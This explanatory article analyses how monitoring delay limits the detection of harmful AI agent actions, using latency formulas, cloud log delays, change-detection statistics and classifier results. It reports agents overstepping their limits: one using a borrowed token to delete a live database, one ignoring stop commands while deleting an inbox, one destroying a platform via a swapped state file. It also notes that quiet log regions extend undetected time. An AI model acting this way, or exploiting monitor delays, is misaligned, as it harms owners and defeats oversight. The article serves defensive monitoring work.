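# How monitoring delay affects the detection of harmful actions by AI agents

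## What is monitoring latency, and what is it made of?

Monitoring latency is the time between a harmful action by an AI agent and the moment when someone or something can respond to it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model reads the conversation so far, produces either text or a tool call, and has the tool's output added to the conversation before the next step. The loop continues without a human reading it, so an agent can take many more steps after a harmful action before anyone learns of it. Exposure is the number of actions the agent takes, or the amount of harm it does, during the latency.

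### One deletion in seven stages

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. It was working in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent then looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single instruction to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The instruction took nine seconds to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

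Neither Crane nor Railway describes a monitor reading the agent's actions at the time of the deletion. If there had been one, the deletion would have passed through seven stages.

1. The action runs. Railway's system receives the instruction and obeys it. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a deletion sent this way took effect at once and offered no undo, although the same deletion in the company's web dashboard came with a 48-hour grace period.

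2. Software writes a log entry. A log is the stored record of what an agent did, when, and with what result. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a broader definition that covers any record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. One action can leave entries in several places. Here the programming tool could have recorded where the token came from, while Railway could have recorded only a valid request.

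3. The entry travels to a place where the monitor can read it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) lists transmitting, storing and accessing log data as separate steps after generating it, and each can hold an entry up. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, found that practitioners struggle with logs scattered over many machines. They also cite a warning that communication delays rule out an instantaneous record of every agent in a large system.

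4. A monitor reads the entry. A monitor is a person, a rule or a model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. Pramod and colleagues define an automated one by its view (which part of the record it sees), its cadence (at which messages it looks) and a scoring function that rates how suspicious the latest step is. The cadence sets the wait at this stage: an entry that arrives just after one look stays unread until the next.

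5. The monitor gathers enough evidence to raise an alert, which is a notice that something may be wrong and needs a decision. In the scheme of Pramod and colleagues this happens when the score first reaches a chosen threshold. One entry may not be enough. Abdelwahab points out that the PocketOS request was authenticated, and that Railway's system treated it as it would treat a request from an ordinary deployment script. A monitor would have needed the earlier steps, the testing task and the borrowed token, to tell the two apart.

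6. Someone triages the alert, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. Triage exists because monitors raise false alarms, alerts set off by harmless behaviour. In NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) this work falls to incident handlers, who verify that an incident has occurred and put the responses in order of priority. The authority to shut down a critical service may lie higher up, with the organisation's leadership, and then the alert waits again. A participant in one of the workshops behind the study by Rao and colleagues put the difficulty as a question: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

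7. Someone or something stops the agent. This sounds like a formality and isn't one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an agent called OpenClaw start mass-deleting the messages in her inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Yue's account of failing to stop it from a phone and running to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost the instruction to ask for approval when its software condensed the conversation, and it carried on through repeated commands to stop.

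If t₁ is the moment when the action runs and t₇ is the moment when a responder has a working means of stopping the agent, the monitoring latency is t₇ − t₁, the sum of the six gaps between the stages. Speeding up one stage therefore reduces the latency only by that stage's share. A monitor that reads every entry within a millisecond helps little if its alert waits overnight for a person to open it. Yue, by contrast, was watching the agent, recognised the harm and had every right to end it, so nearly all the delay was in the last gap.

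At PocketOS, one person, Crane, handled the middle stages. Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had noticed it, understood what it meant and alerted Railway's chief executive in a public post. That is quick for a person, but the deletion took only nine seconds.

### Checking before and reviewing after

The seven stages, in that order, describe a review after action, which engineers also call asynchronous monitoring. The monitor reads the log while the agent continues or after it has finished. In a check before action, or synchronous monitoring, the review must finish before the action may run.

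Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of this kind in use. When the coding agent Claude Code proposes a shell command or another action with real potential for damage, a second model judges it first. If that model refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the check. Anthropic built the check to block, among other things, an agent that meets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other access tokens, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did before it deleted anything.

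With a check before action, the reading and the judging happen before t₁. If the check stops a harmful action, that action never occurs and the clock never starts. The agent and its user still experience a delay, because work pauses until the verdict comes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that monitors consisting of a second language model can inspect an output before a tool executes it, but that calling them often adds expense and latency. A harmful action that the check misses goes on to the log and the later stages like any other, so an operator who checks beforehand still has to consider latency.

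Review can happen very soon after an action. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that intervenes after each step an agent completes. Each rule names a tool and describes a condition. When the agent has just used that tool, the system checks whether the condition holds, for example whether a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent must delete the copy, confirm that nothing else is exposed and abandon the task. The review therefore waits for only one step, but the file is still exposed briefly, and deleting the copy helps only if nobody has taken it in the meantime.

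Railway's own remedy was to make every deletion wait 48 hours before it becomes final, rather than to add a faster monitor or a check. An agent can still issue the instruction instantly, but the owner can reverse it during that time.

### Two aims with two deadlines

Monitoring serves two aims: to prevent the harm now under way, and to learn from it so as to prevent the next one.

Prevention, the first aim, works only if the latency is shorter than the time it takes for the action to become irreversible. Ten minutes was too long for a deletion that became final in seconds. If the 48-hour rule had been in force that Friday, Crane would still have had almost two days to act after the same delay. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* makes reversibility one of three factors that decide how much an agent needs live monitoring, along with the stakes of its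 actions and the range of things its design allows it to do. Its list of irreversible actions includes payments, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages.

Pramod and colleagues give the time limit an exact form. In the record of an agent's run they mark two messages. E is the first in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the tool call that accomplishes the harmful goal. The stretch between them is the harm window:

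W = [E, O_exec]

If t\* is the message at which the monitor first raises a flag, the flag is in time when E ≤ t\* ≤ O_exec. In their worked example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 correctly identifies the harm but comes too late to prevent it. A flag at message 1 also gets no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet and stopping it would only disrupt its work. In their collection, the median window for a timely flag is ten messages when a user has split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the harmful instruction was hidden in a tool's output.

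This measure covers only part of the latency. It counts messages instead of seconds and treats a flag as if it blocked the run automatically. A flag at message 67 would get full credit, but no person could triage the alert before message 68. When a person must decide whether to stop the run, the useful part of the window ends before O_exec.

Many harms also happen gradually. Yue's inbox lost its messages over a period of time, so a late stop could still save the rest. The PocketOS deletion was a single act, so a late stop could not interrupt it. Every second cut from the latency helps when harm accumulates, but a cut helps with a single irreversible act only if the response then comes before the act. Real cases mix the two kinds of harm. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the database with all the customer's data, which Crane did not yet know would happen when he wrote about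 thirty hours after the deletion. But the recovery could not undo the disruption on the Saturday before it, when people arrived at rental counters to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were.

Delay matters far less when the purpose of monitoring is to learn from an incident. Someone who reads the log a week later can still work out which token the agent used, why that token could delete a database, and what to change. Railway altered its deletion rule within days, which was too late to help PocketOS but protects every other customer whose agent sends the same instruction. Rao and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which findings from monitoring a system in real use inform its design and its pre-release tests.

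For this purpose the quality of the record matters more than its speed. Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes its reply, which said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the testing environment. The explanation fits the facts, but the model wrote it after the event in answer to an angry question, so a log made at the time is better evidence. Whether that log still exists when someone needs it depends on the retention period, the time an operator keeps logs before deleting them. The audit window, the stretch of past activity that an audit covers, must also go back far enough to include the event.

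Learning from an incident also has a deadline, though a looser one, since the lessons need to be in place before the same harm happens again. NIST's earlier model, which dated from a time when incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two, left the lessons to a formal review at the end. In its 2025 guidance, NIST says that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to finish. The system of Xiao and colleagues goes further by having the agent write a new rule from the incident once it has contained the damage. The system then checks every later plan against that rule before the agent acts.

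### Why financial markets are a source of evidence

Researchers cannot easily learn from AI agents alone how much a given delay matters. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's unsettled questions, and report that companies have little incentive to publish their incidents. Financial markets have a longer and far more precise record. Exchanges timestamp orders and trades, often to the microsecond, so researchers can reconstruct who could have known what at each moment. Exchanges and regulators have also changed the rules on who sees information first and how long everyone else must wait. Because these changes take effect on known dates, researchers can compare a market before and after a change, or compare it with a market the change didn't affect.

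Market microstructure is the study of how trading rules, data and speed shape prices, and of who profits. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain amount of something, either at a stated price or at the best price available. A quote is a price at which a trader publicly offers to buy or sell. The exchange sends out quotes and completed trades in a stream of messages called the data feed, and it may sell a faster or fuller feed at a higher price. Subscribers to different feeds belong to different access tiers, which are classes of readers defined by what part of the record they may see and how soon. Price discovery is the process by which trading moves new information into prices.

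The cost of being late in a market can be calculated. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $101, and news arrives that makes it worth $105. If a trader receives the news first and buys before the dealer can withdraw the quote, the dealer loses $4. Economists call this kind of loss to a better-informed trader adverse selection. Dealers who expect such losses protect themselves by quoting worse prices to everybody, so the cost also falls on people who weren't trying to trade first.

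The dealer and the overseer of an AI agent must both act on a record that may already be out of date, but their losses differ in kind. The dealer's $4 goes to the faster trader, while nobody gained from the deletion of the PocketOS database. Market data can therefore show how a delay changes who can act in time, but estimating the damage an agent does during that delay requires cases involving agents.

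## How much can an agent do before anyone can stop it?

When an agent does harm at a steady rate, the exposure is that rate multiplied by the monitoring latency. If the agent takes r harmful actions a second, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the delays in seconds at each stage between an action and a working response, then

exposure = r × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The number of actions an agent can take before someone stops it is the sum of the delays multiplied by the agent's rate of action, so a one-minute delay in transferring a log file allows as many actions as a minute spent looking for the right password.

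If a monitor reads the log in batches, once every T minutes, each entry waits between zero and T minutes to be read. If harm is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle, the average wait is T/2. A monitor that reads every ten minutes therefore adds a delay of five minutes on average and ten at most.

### A worked example

Take an agent that performs two harmful actions a second. Its log entries need five minutes to reach the monitor, which reads them in ten-minute batches. A person then spends 20 minutes on triage and two more on stopping the agent. With the average wait for a batch:

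latency = 5 + 5 + 20 + 2 = 32 minutes = 1,920 seconds

exposure = 2 × 1,920 = 3,840 actions

If the first harmful entry arrives just after a reading, the latency is 37 minutes and the agent gets through 4,440 actions.

If the operator pays for instant log delivery, the latency falls to 27 minutes and the exposure to 3,240 actions, about 16% less. Reading the logs continuously instead of in batches would cut another 600 actions. The agent would still take 2,640 actions, 2,400 of them during triage, which is the longest stage and is done by a person. Halving the triage time would also reduce the exposure to 2,640, with no change to how logs are delivered or read.

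Those 20 minutes may not stay constant either. The *Threat Hunting Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (August 2026) found that activity by AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads for its analysts to assess as manual activity did. If a person needs eight minutes for each alert, three alerts an hour take 24 minutes, but 2.5 times as many take the full hour. Because alerts arrive at uneven intervals, a queue then forms and keeps growing.

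Two actions a second is a modest rate for software. The same report describes a campaign of LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account. The campaign generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or roughly 1,670 a second. At that rate, it would generate about 3.2 million requests in 32 minutes.

Exposure is proportional to the agent's speed, so an operator can also reduce it by slowing the agent down. A limit of one action a second would halve the exposure in the example without faster monitoring, but it would also slow the agent's useful work. Crane complained that Railway's interface had neither a rate limit nor a cooling-off period for destructive operations. A rate limit would not have saved the PocketOS database, since the agent needed only one instruction, but a cooling-off period might have.

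### When the damage finishes first

In September 2026 Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reported a user's account of a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is a little under 480 files a second. Multiplied by the 32 minutes of the worked example, it gives more than 900,000 files, nearly twenty times as many as the agent deleted. The formula needs a ceiling:

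exposure = the smaller of r × latency and S

where S is the total amount the agent can damage before it runs out of things to damage or finishes what it set out to do.

Because the loss cannot exceed S, faster monitoring reduces it only if the latency falls below S/r. If S is 48,000 files and r is 480 a second, the damage is complete after 100 seconds, and any longer latency leads to the same loss. Cutting the latency from 32 minutes to 27, or even to five, would save no files. Cutting it to 50 seconds would save half the files. So even when harm is gradual, the first large improvements in latency may bring no benefit.

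The case also shows why r should count whatever the operator wants to protect. One command can remove a whole folder, so an agent issuing two commands a second may delete hundreds of files in one second. A limit on files deleted per minute would restrict this far more effectively than a limit on commands.

### Racing a single irreversible step

For a single irreversible step, the response has to come first. The security writer Winn Schwartau stated that condition in an approach called time-based security:

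P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the defences hold, D is the time needed to detect the attack, and R is the time needed to respond. For an AI agent, P is the time between its first harmful action and the irreversible step. In the worked example, D averages ten minutes, which covers log delivery and the wait for a batch, and R is the 22 minutes it takes to triage the alert and stop the agent.

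Suppose the irreversible step comes 30 minutes after the first harmful action. Latency averages 32 minutes, but it ranges from 27 to 37 because the wait for a batch can last from zero to ten minutes, so the responder is in time in 30% of cases. If the monitor read the log every two minutes instead, the latency would be between 27 and 29 minutes and the responder would always be in time. The same change would not help if the irreversible step came after 20 minutes, and it would cut the exposure to steady harm by only an eighth. An operator who wants to prevent a single step therefore needs to know the deadline and the worst likely latency, because when the two are close, even a short stage can determine whether the responder is in time.

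The operator can also lengthen P, as Railway did with its 48-hour grace period. Abdelwahab describes the company's general approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A check before an action affects the same side of the inequality because it delays the action.

### How late cloud logs arrive

The five-minute log delivery time in the worked example matches the average for CloudTrail, which records the instructions that users and programs send to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after an instruction, which AWS does not guarantee.

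*How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) tested that figure on a week of logs from the accounts of Tracebit, an intrusion detection company. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox could find nothing unusual about the entries that took several hours.

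The delay also depended on how busy the account was. In the busiest region of Tracebit's busiest account, entries took 2 minutes 44 seconds on average. In its quietest region, nearly all took the full five minutes. Cox guesses that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer at the first entry, collects later entries in the same file, and delivers the file when the timer runs out. A further sample of up to a thousand entries from each account and region fitted this model well.

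If Cox is right, the T/2 rule fails in quiet regions, where an operator would most want it to hold. The rule assumes that the timer runs independently of the agent. In a busy region that is nearly true, because other traffic has usually started the timer already, and the average wait is close to two and a half minutes. In a quiet region the agent's own first action starts the timer, so that action always waits the full five minutes. An agent could end up in a quiet region by accident, and Cox notes that anyone who wanted to stay undetected for longer would do well to choose one.

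Other services are slower. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for the core services of Microsoft 365, including email and file storage, again without a guarantee. Google's documentation for Workspace, its office suite, lists a couple of minutes for most logs, including those for email, files and its AI assistant Gemini. Calendar entries can take tens of minutes. Token logs, which record other programs' access to users' accounts, take a couple of hours. This delay matters because the PocketOS agent used a borrowed access token to get into a system it should not have accessed.

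The table puts these delays into the worked example and leaves its other stages as they were.

| Log | Typical delivery delay | Total latency | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, most logs | about 2 minutes | 29 minutes | 3,480 |
| AWS CloudTrail | about 5 minutes | 32 minutes | 3,840 |
| Microsoft 365, core services | 60 to 90 minutes | 87 to 117 minutes | 10,440 to 14,040 |
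| Google Workspace, token logs | about 2 hours | 147 minutes | 17,640 |

In the last two rows, log delivery replaces triage as the longest stage, so hiring more people to read alerts would barely help. These delivery delays apply only to operators who rely on the cloud provider's log. The software that runs the agent can write its own log immediately, but that log covers only what passes through the software.

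### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

Security companies time human intruders, many of whom now use AI, but nobody has published comparable statistics on how quickly misbehaving agents do damage. Comparing agents with these intruders is fair when an agent breaks into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. CrowdStrike and Mandiant (Google's incident-response business) sell detection and response services, and their figures cover the intrusions they observed or investigated.

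CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (February 2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first system entered to others on the network. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

If the protection time is 29 minutes, the operator in the worked example is three minutes too late. Instant log delivery would cut the latency to 27 minutes, leaving two minutes to spare. But 29 minutes is an average, and it makes a poor deadline because many intrusions are faster. The four-minute theft would have begun long before triage was over. In the 27-second breakout, the two minutes needed to stop the intruder would be too long even if every earlier stage were instant.

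Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to a second group, which may use it for ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), says the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. The initial break-in tends to look minor, for example ordinary malware from a malicious advertisement. An analyst who ranks alerts by how serious they look will put this one near the bottom of the queue, so Mandiant advises treating such alerts as urgent.

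Its median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone finds out, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Fourteen days is 630 times the latency in the worked example. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days.

The gap arises because the example assumes that the monitor recognises the harm the first time it reads about it. According to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), long-term intruders favour devices at the edge of a network that produce little of the usual security data, and they look like administrators because they use genuine credentials and built-in tools. In 48% of the investigations, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside organisation (34%) or from the attackers themselves (14%). Faster log delivery would not have noticeably helped these victims.

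The median probably overstates how long a typical intrusion lasts, since a company that stops an intruder within minutes has little reason to call in Mandiant. It is also a poor guide to how long an agent's blunder would go undetected, because people soon notice a missing database. It would be more useful for estimating how long an agent could copy data undetected if it left everything working.

### Two deleted databases

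Crane noticed the nine-second deletion at PocketOS within ten minutes, but recovery took about two days. Railway stored the backups that Crane knew about in the same volume as the database, so the deletion erased them too. PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could find, which was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

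Railway had another copy. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but that the agent's instruction had also made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirming that the team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday, 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, possibly because of a time difference, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

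The restoration took half an hour out of roughly two days, and the accounts don't fully explain the rest. Crane's original post quotes Cooper's reply to the first public alert, but Crane later said that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out.

The other case happened two months earlier, on the evening of Thursday 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, gives an hour-by-hour account. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and records what it has built in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

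The agent began deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform files from the old computer, and the agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a course platform with two and a half years of students' work. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which removed everything on the list. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. Here, the agent destroyed the platform while trying to remove harmless duplicates.

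Grigorev learned of the deletion at about 11 p.m., after checking the site and finding it down. The automatic backups were gone too. Grigorev contacted AWS around midnight and paid for faster support. By about 12:30 a.m., AWS had confirmed that it held a snapshot of the database that customers couldn't see. Restoring the database took until the following night, about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion, the set-up mistake behind it and the recovery with AWS's help.

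AWS took about an hour and a half after the deletion to establish that a copy existed, then most of a day to restore it. Railway took more than 30 hours to establish that a copy existed, but only 30 minutes to restore it. Both owners recovered their data from a copy that only the provider could reach. Neither Crane nor Grigorev could have said that night whether the deletion was reversible, so neither knew the value of P.

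Unlike Crane, Grigorev had been following the agent's work as it happened, so log delivery and batching caused no delay. Before running the destroy command, the agent announced it and said that removing the items through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev read this, thought it logical and let the agent continue. The command was dangerous because of the old state file, which Grigorev had not noticed the agent putting in place.

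## Why does a monitor that sees everything at once still need time?

Even a monitor that received and read every log entry instantly could need hundreds of actions to recognise harm, because a single action often has an innocent explanation and suspicion builds only over several actions.

Even a reader who knows how a run ended can struggle to identify the step that decided it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 107 failed runs by two AI agents on programming tasks. They restarted the agents from intermediate points and measured how often they then succeeded. Four leading language models had tried to identify the step where each run went wrong. At 66% of the steps they picked, the agent's chance of success did not drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. These agents made coding mistakes rather than doing damage,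 but a live monitor has a harder job than the four models because it cannot see how the run ends.

### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The observer wants to notice the change quickly while raising few false alarms. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method for industrial quality control.

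Suppose a monitor records only whether each of an agent's actions opens a file containing credentials, and applies CUSUM to that record. In this invented example, an agent doing normal work opens such a file in 10% of its actions, and an agent searching for access tokens does so in 14.5%.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. For each action, the monitor divides the action's probability under harmful behaviour by its probability under normal behaviour, and takes the logarithm. Opening a credential file gives ln(14.5/10), or about +0.37. Any other action gives ln(85.5/90), or about −0.05.
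3. The monitor adds that number to the score. If the total falls below zero, the score goes back to zero.
4. When the score reaches a threshold h, the monitor raises an alert.

If xₙ is the nth action, p₁ its probability under harmful behaviour and p₀ its probability under normal behaviour, the score is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)))

The reset in step 3 stops an agent from building up a negative sum that would offset later harmful actions. Normal work lowers the sum by about 0.009 per action on average, so without the reset, 10,000 normal actions would take it to about −90. It would then take about 9,000 harmful actions to bring the sum back to zero.

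The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. To keep false alarms an average of γ observations apart, a threshold of ln(γ) is high enough, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). For one false alarm in a million actions, the threshold is 13.8. An agent starting from a score of zero would have to open 38 credential files in a row to reach it.

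### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any such method can be. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is approximately

delay = ln(γ)/D

The delay is the average number of observations between the change and the alert, assuming the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful history. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that CUSUM achieves this delay as γ grows. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same formula for the limit under a less strict criterion, which averages over histories instead of assuming the worst one.

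D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly each observation distinguishes harmful from normal behaviour. It is the average amount that one action adds to the sum once the behaviour has become harmful:

D = Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x))

For the credential files, D = 0.145 × 0.3716 − 0.855 × 0.0513, or about 0.01. The score rises by about D per action, so it takes about ln(γ)/D actions to reach the required ln(γ).

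When γ is a million and D is 0.01, the delay is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,380 actions. When D is 0.1, the delay is about 138 actions. D would be 0.1 if the token-hunting agent opened credential files in about 26% of its actions, or if the monitor recorded something more informative, such as whether the file was relevant to the task. The table converts these delays into time for an agent that takes two actions a second.

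| Average actions between false alarms (γ) | Delay when D = 0.01 | Delay when D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,380 actions, 11.5 minutes | 138 actions, 69 seconds |
| 1 billion | 2,070 actions, 17 minutes | 207 actions, 104 seconds |

A better signal can therefore save more time than a faster pipeline. The 32-minute latency in the earlier worked example did not include the time needed to gather evidence. Adding 11.5 minutes for a weak signal brings the total to 43.5 minutes. Instant log delivery would save five minutes, while raising D from 0.01 to 0.1 would save more than ten.

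The formula also shows why harm takes longer to detect when an agent spreads it over more actions. If the agent hunts half as hard, opening credential files in 12.25% of its actions, D falls to about 0.0026, roughly a quarter of its former value, and the delay rises to about 5,200 actions, or 44 minutes. By the time of the alert, the agent has opened about 118 more credential files than normal work would require, compared with about 62 for the agent that hunted harder.

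The calculation makes assumptions that don't hold for real agents. It treats observations as independent, but an agent's actions depend on one another, so a second suspicious action usually adds less evidence than the first. It also requires the monitor to know both the normal and the harmful pattern of behaviour. Lorden partly removed that requirement with a version of CUSUM that considers a whole family of possible harmful patterns and has approximately the same delay when false alarms are rare. The monitor still has to know what normal behaviour looks like, and that varies by task. For example, an agent moving a company's passwords to a new system will open credential files all day. The formula also assumes that the harmful behaviour continues until the alert, but the PocketOS deletion was a single instruction, so there was no time for a sum to build up.

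### What speeds up a real detector

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared Lorden's limit with real detectors. The detectors had to notice when a language model starts to hallucinate, meaning it writes things its source material does not support. The observations were tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, with 33 measurements for each token. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained hallucinations.

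Itkin estimated D at about 3.5, far higher than in the agent example. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the lower limit on delay was 1.3 tokens. That false-alarm rate was lenient, since a typical text was only about 120 tokens long. The fastest detector caught only 24% of hallucinations and took 11.5 tokens on those. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, depending on the detector.

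Itkin also worked out where the fastest detector's speed came from. A simple linear score that judged each token separately had a delay of 30.8 tokens. A more flexible score, also judging each token separately and using the same measurements, cut the delay to 17.9. Adding CUSUM to the flexible score reduced it to 13.4, and a neural network that reads the text in sequence reached 11.5, although the last improvement was within the margin of error. So about two-thirds of the gain came from judging each token better, and much less came from accumulating evidence over time.

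Itkin had the model answer each question five more times and measured how much those answers contradicted the original. This added information to the measurements, but the detector was no faster because its score did not use that information.

### False alarms when harm is rare

If a monitor wrongly flags one action in a million, an agent taking two actions a second triggers a false alarm about every six days. A thousand such agents trigger one every 500 seconds, or about 1,200 a week. If one of those agents does real harm each week, only about one alert in 1,200 is genuine, even if the monitor never misses. This is the base-rate problem, in which false alarms outnumber real ones because harm is rare, even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake.

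The genuine alert then has to wait in a queue. An analyst working 24 hours a day and spending eight minutes on each alert would be busy 96% of the time. If the alerts arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 96 minutes before the analyst opens one.

Raising γ to a billion cuts the false alarms from the whole group to about one every six days. With D at 0.01, the monitor takes nearly six minutes longer to raise an alert, but the overall response is much faster because the analyst can usually open the alert immediately. With D at 0.1, the extra delay is only 35 seconds.

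Another solution is to have a second model do the first round of triage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads Claude's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it writes. When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system blocks or allows it based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

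In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges (55,000 per million), while the full system flagged 0.05% (500 per million). Human analysts could not have handled all of the probe's escalations. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the full system adds about 1% in extra computation.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and in use it keeps a running average, so that one odd token cannot block a harmless answer. Like a higher CUSUM threshold, averaging delays detection, because scores have to stay high for several tokens before the system reacts.

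### How quickly classifiers flag unsafe text

Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba's safety classifier, judges each token as another model writes it. It flags a response when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), human annotators marked the earliest unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses, and the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. In another 569 samples, which included the model's reasoning and were less orderly than finished answers, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

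The classifier detects unsafe responses faster when the operator allows more false alarms. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, tested its smallest version on the same 813 responses. When they allowed it to flag up to 5% of safe responses, it detected 84.7% of the unsafe ones, with a median delay of 7 tokens. At a limit of 1%, it detected 61.0%, and the median delay rose to 17 tokens. In Lorden's model, a stricter threshold only delays the alert. But real responses end, so the classifier misses an unsafe response if it would have needed more tokens to flag it.

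The false-alarm limits did not hold exactly on new material either. Zibakhsh and colleagues set them using one collection of safe responses, but on another collection the classifier flagged 8.6% instead of 5%, and 1.9% instead of 1%. An operator who plans triage around a false-alarm rate measured in testing may therefore get nearly twice as many false alarms as expected in use.

Comparing two versions of their own detector by detection rate alone would favor the slower version. The one trained with labels marking where the unsafe content began detected 83.6% of unsafe responses at the 5% limit, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A pilot version trained without those labels detected slightly more, 85.0%, but took 25 tokens.

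All these delays are short in real time. The small model in the tests wrote 181 tokens a second with Qwen3Guard-Stream running alongside it, so even 17 tokens took less than a tenth of a second. Checking the text need not add much delay either. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that checks text in chunks of about ten tokens. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, less than the 62.5 milliseconds or more that the model needed to write the next chunk at the speeds tested.

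### How early a failing agent shows it

Evidence that an agent is failing usually takes longer to appear. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, examined failed runs from three collections of conversations and two collections of agent tasks. Three language models read each complete run and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. They rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant, and on average the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through the run. Human annotators found the same pattern in a sample of 50 runs. In Lorden's formula, D may be close to zero for most of a run, so even a very good monitor has little evidence to accumulate during that time.

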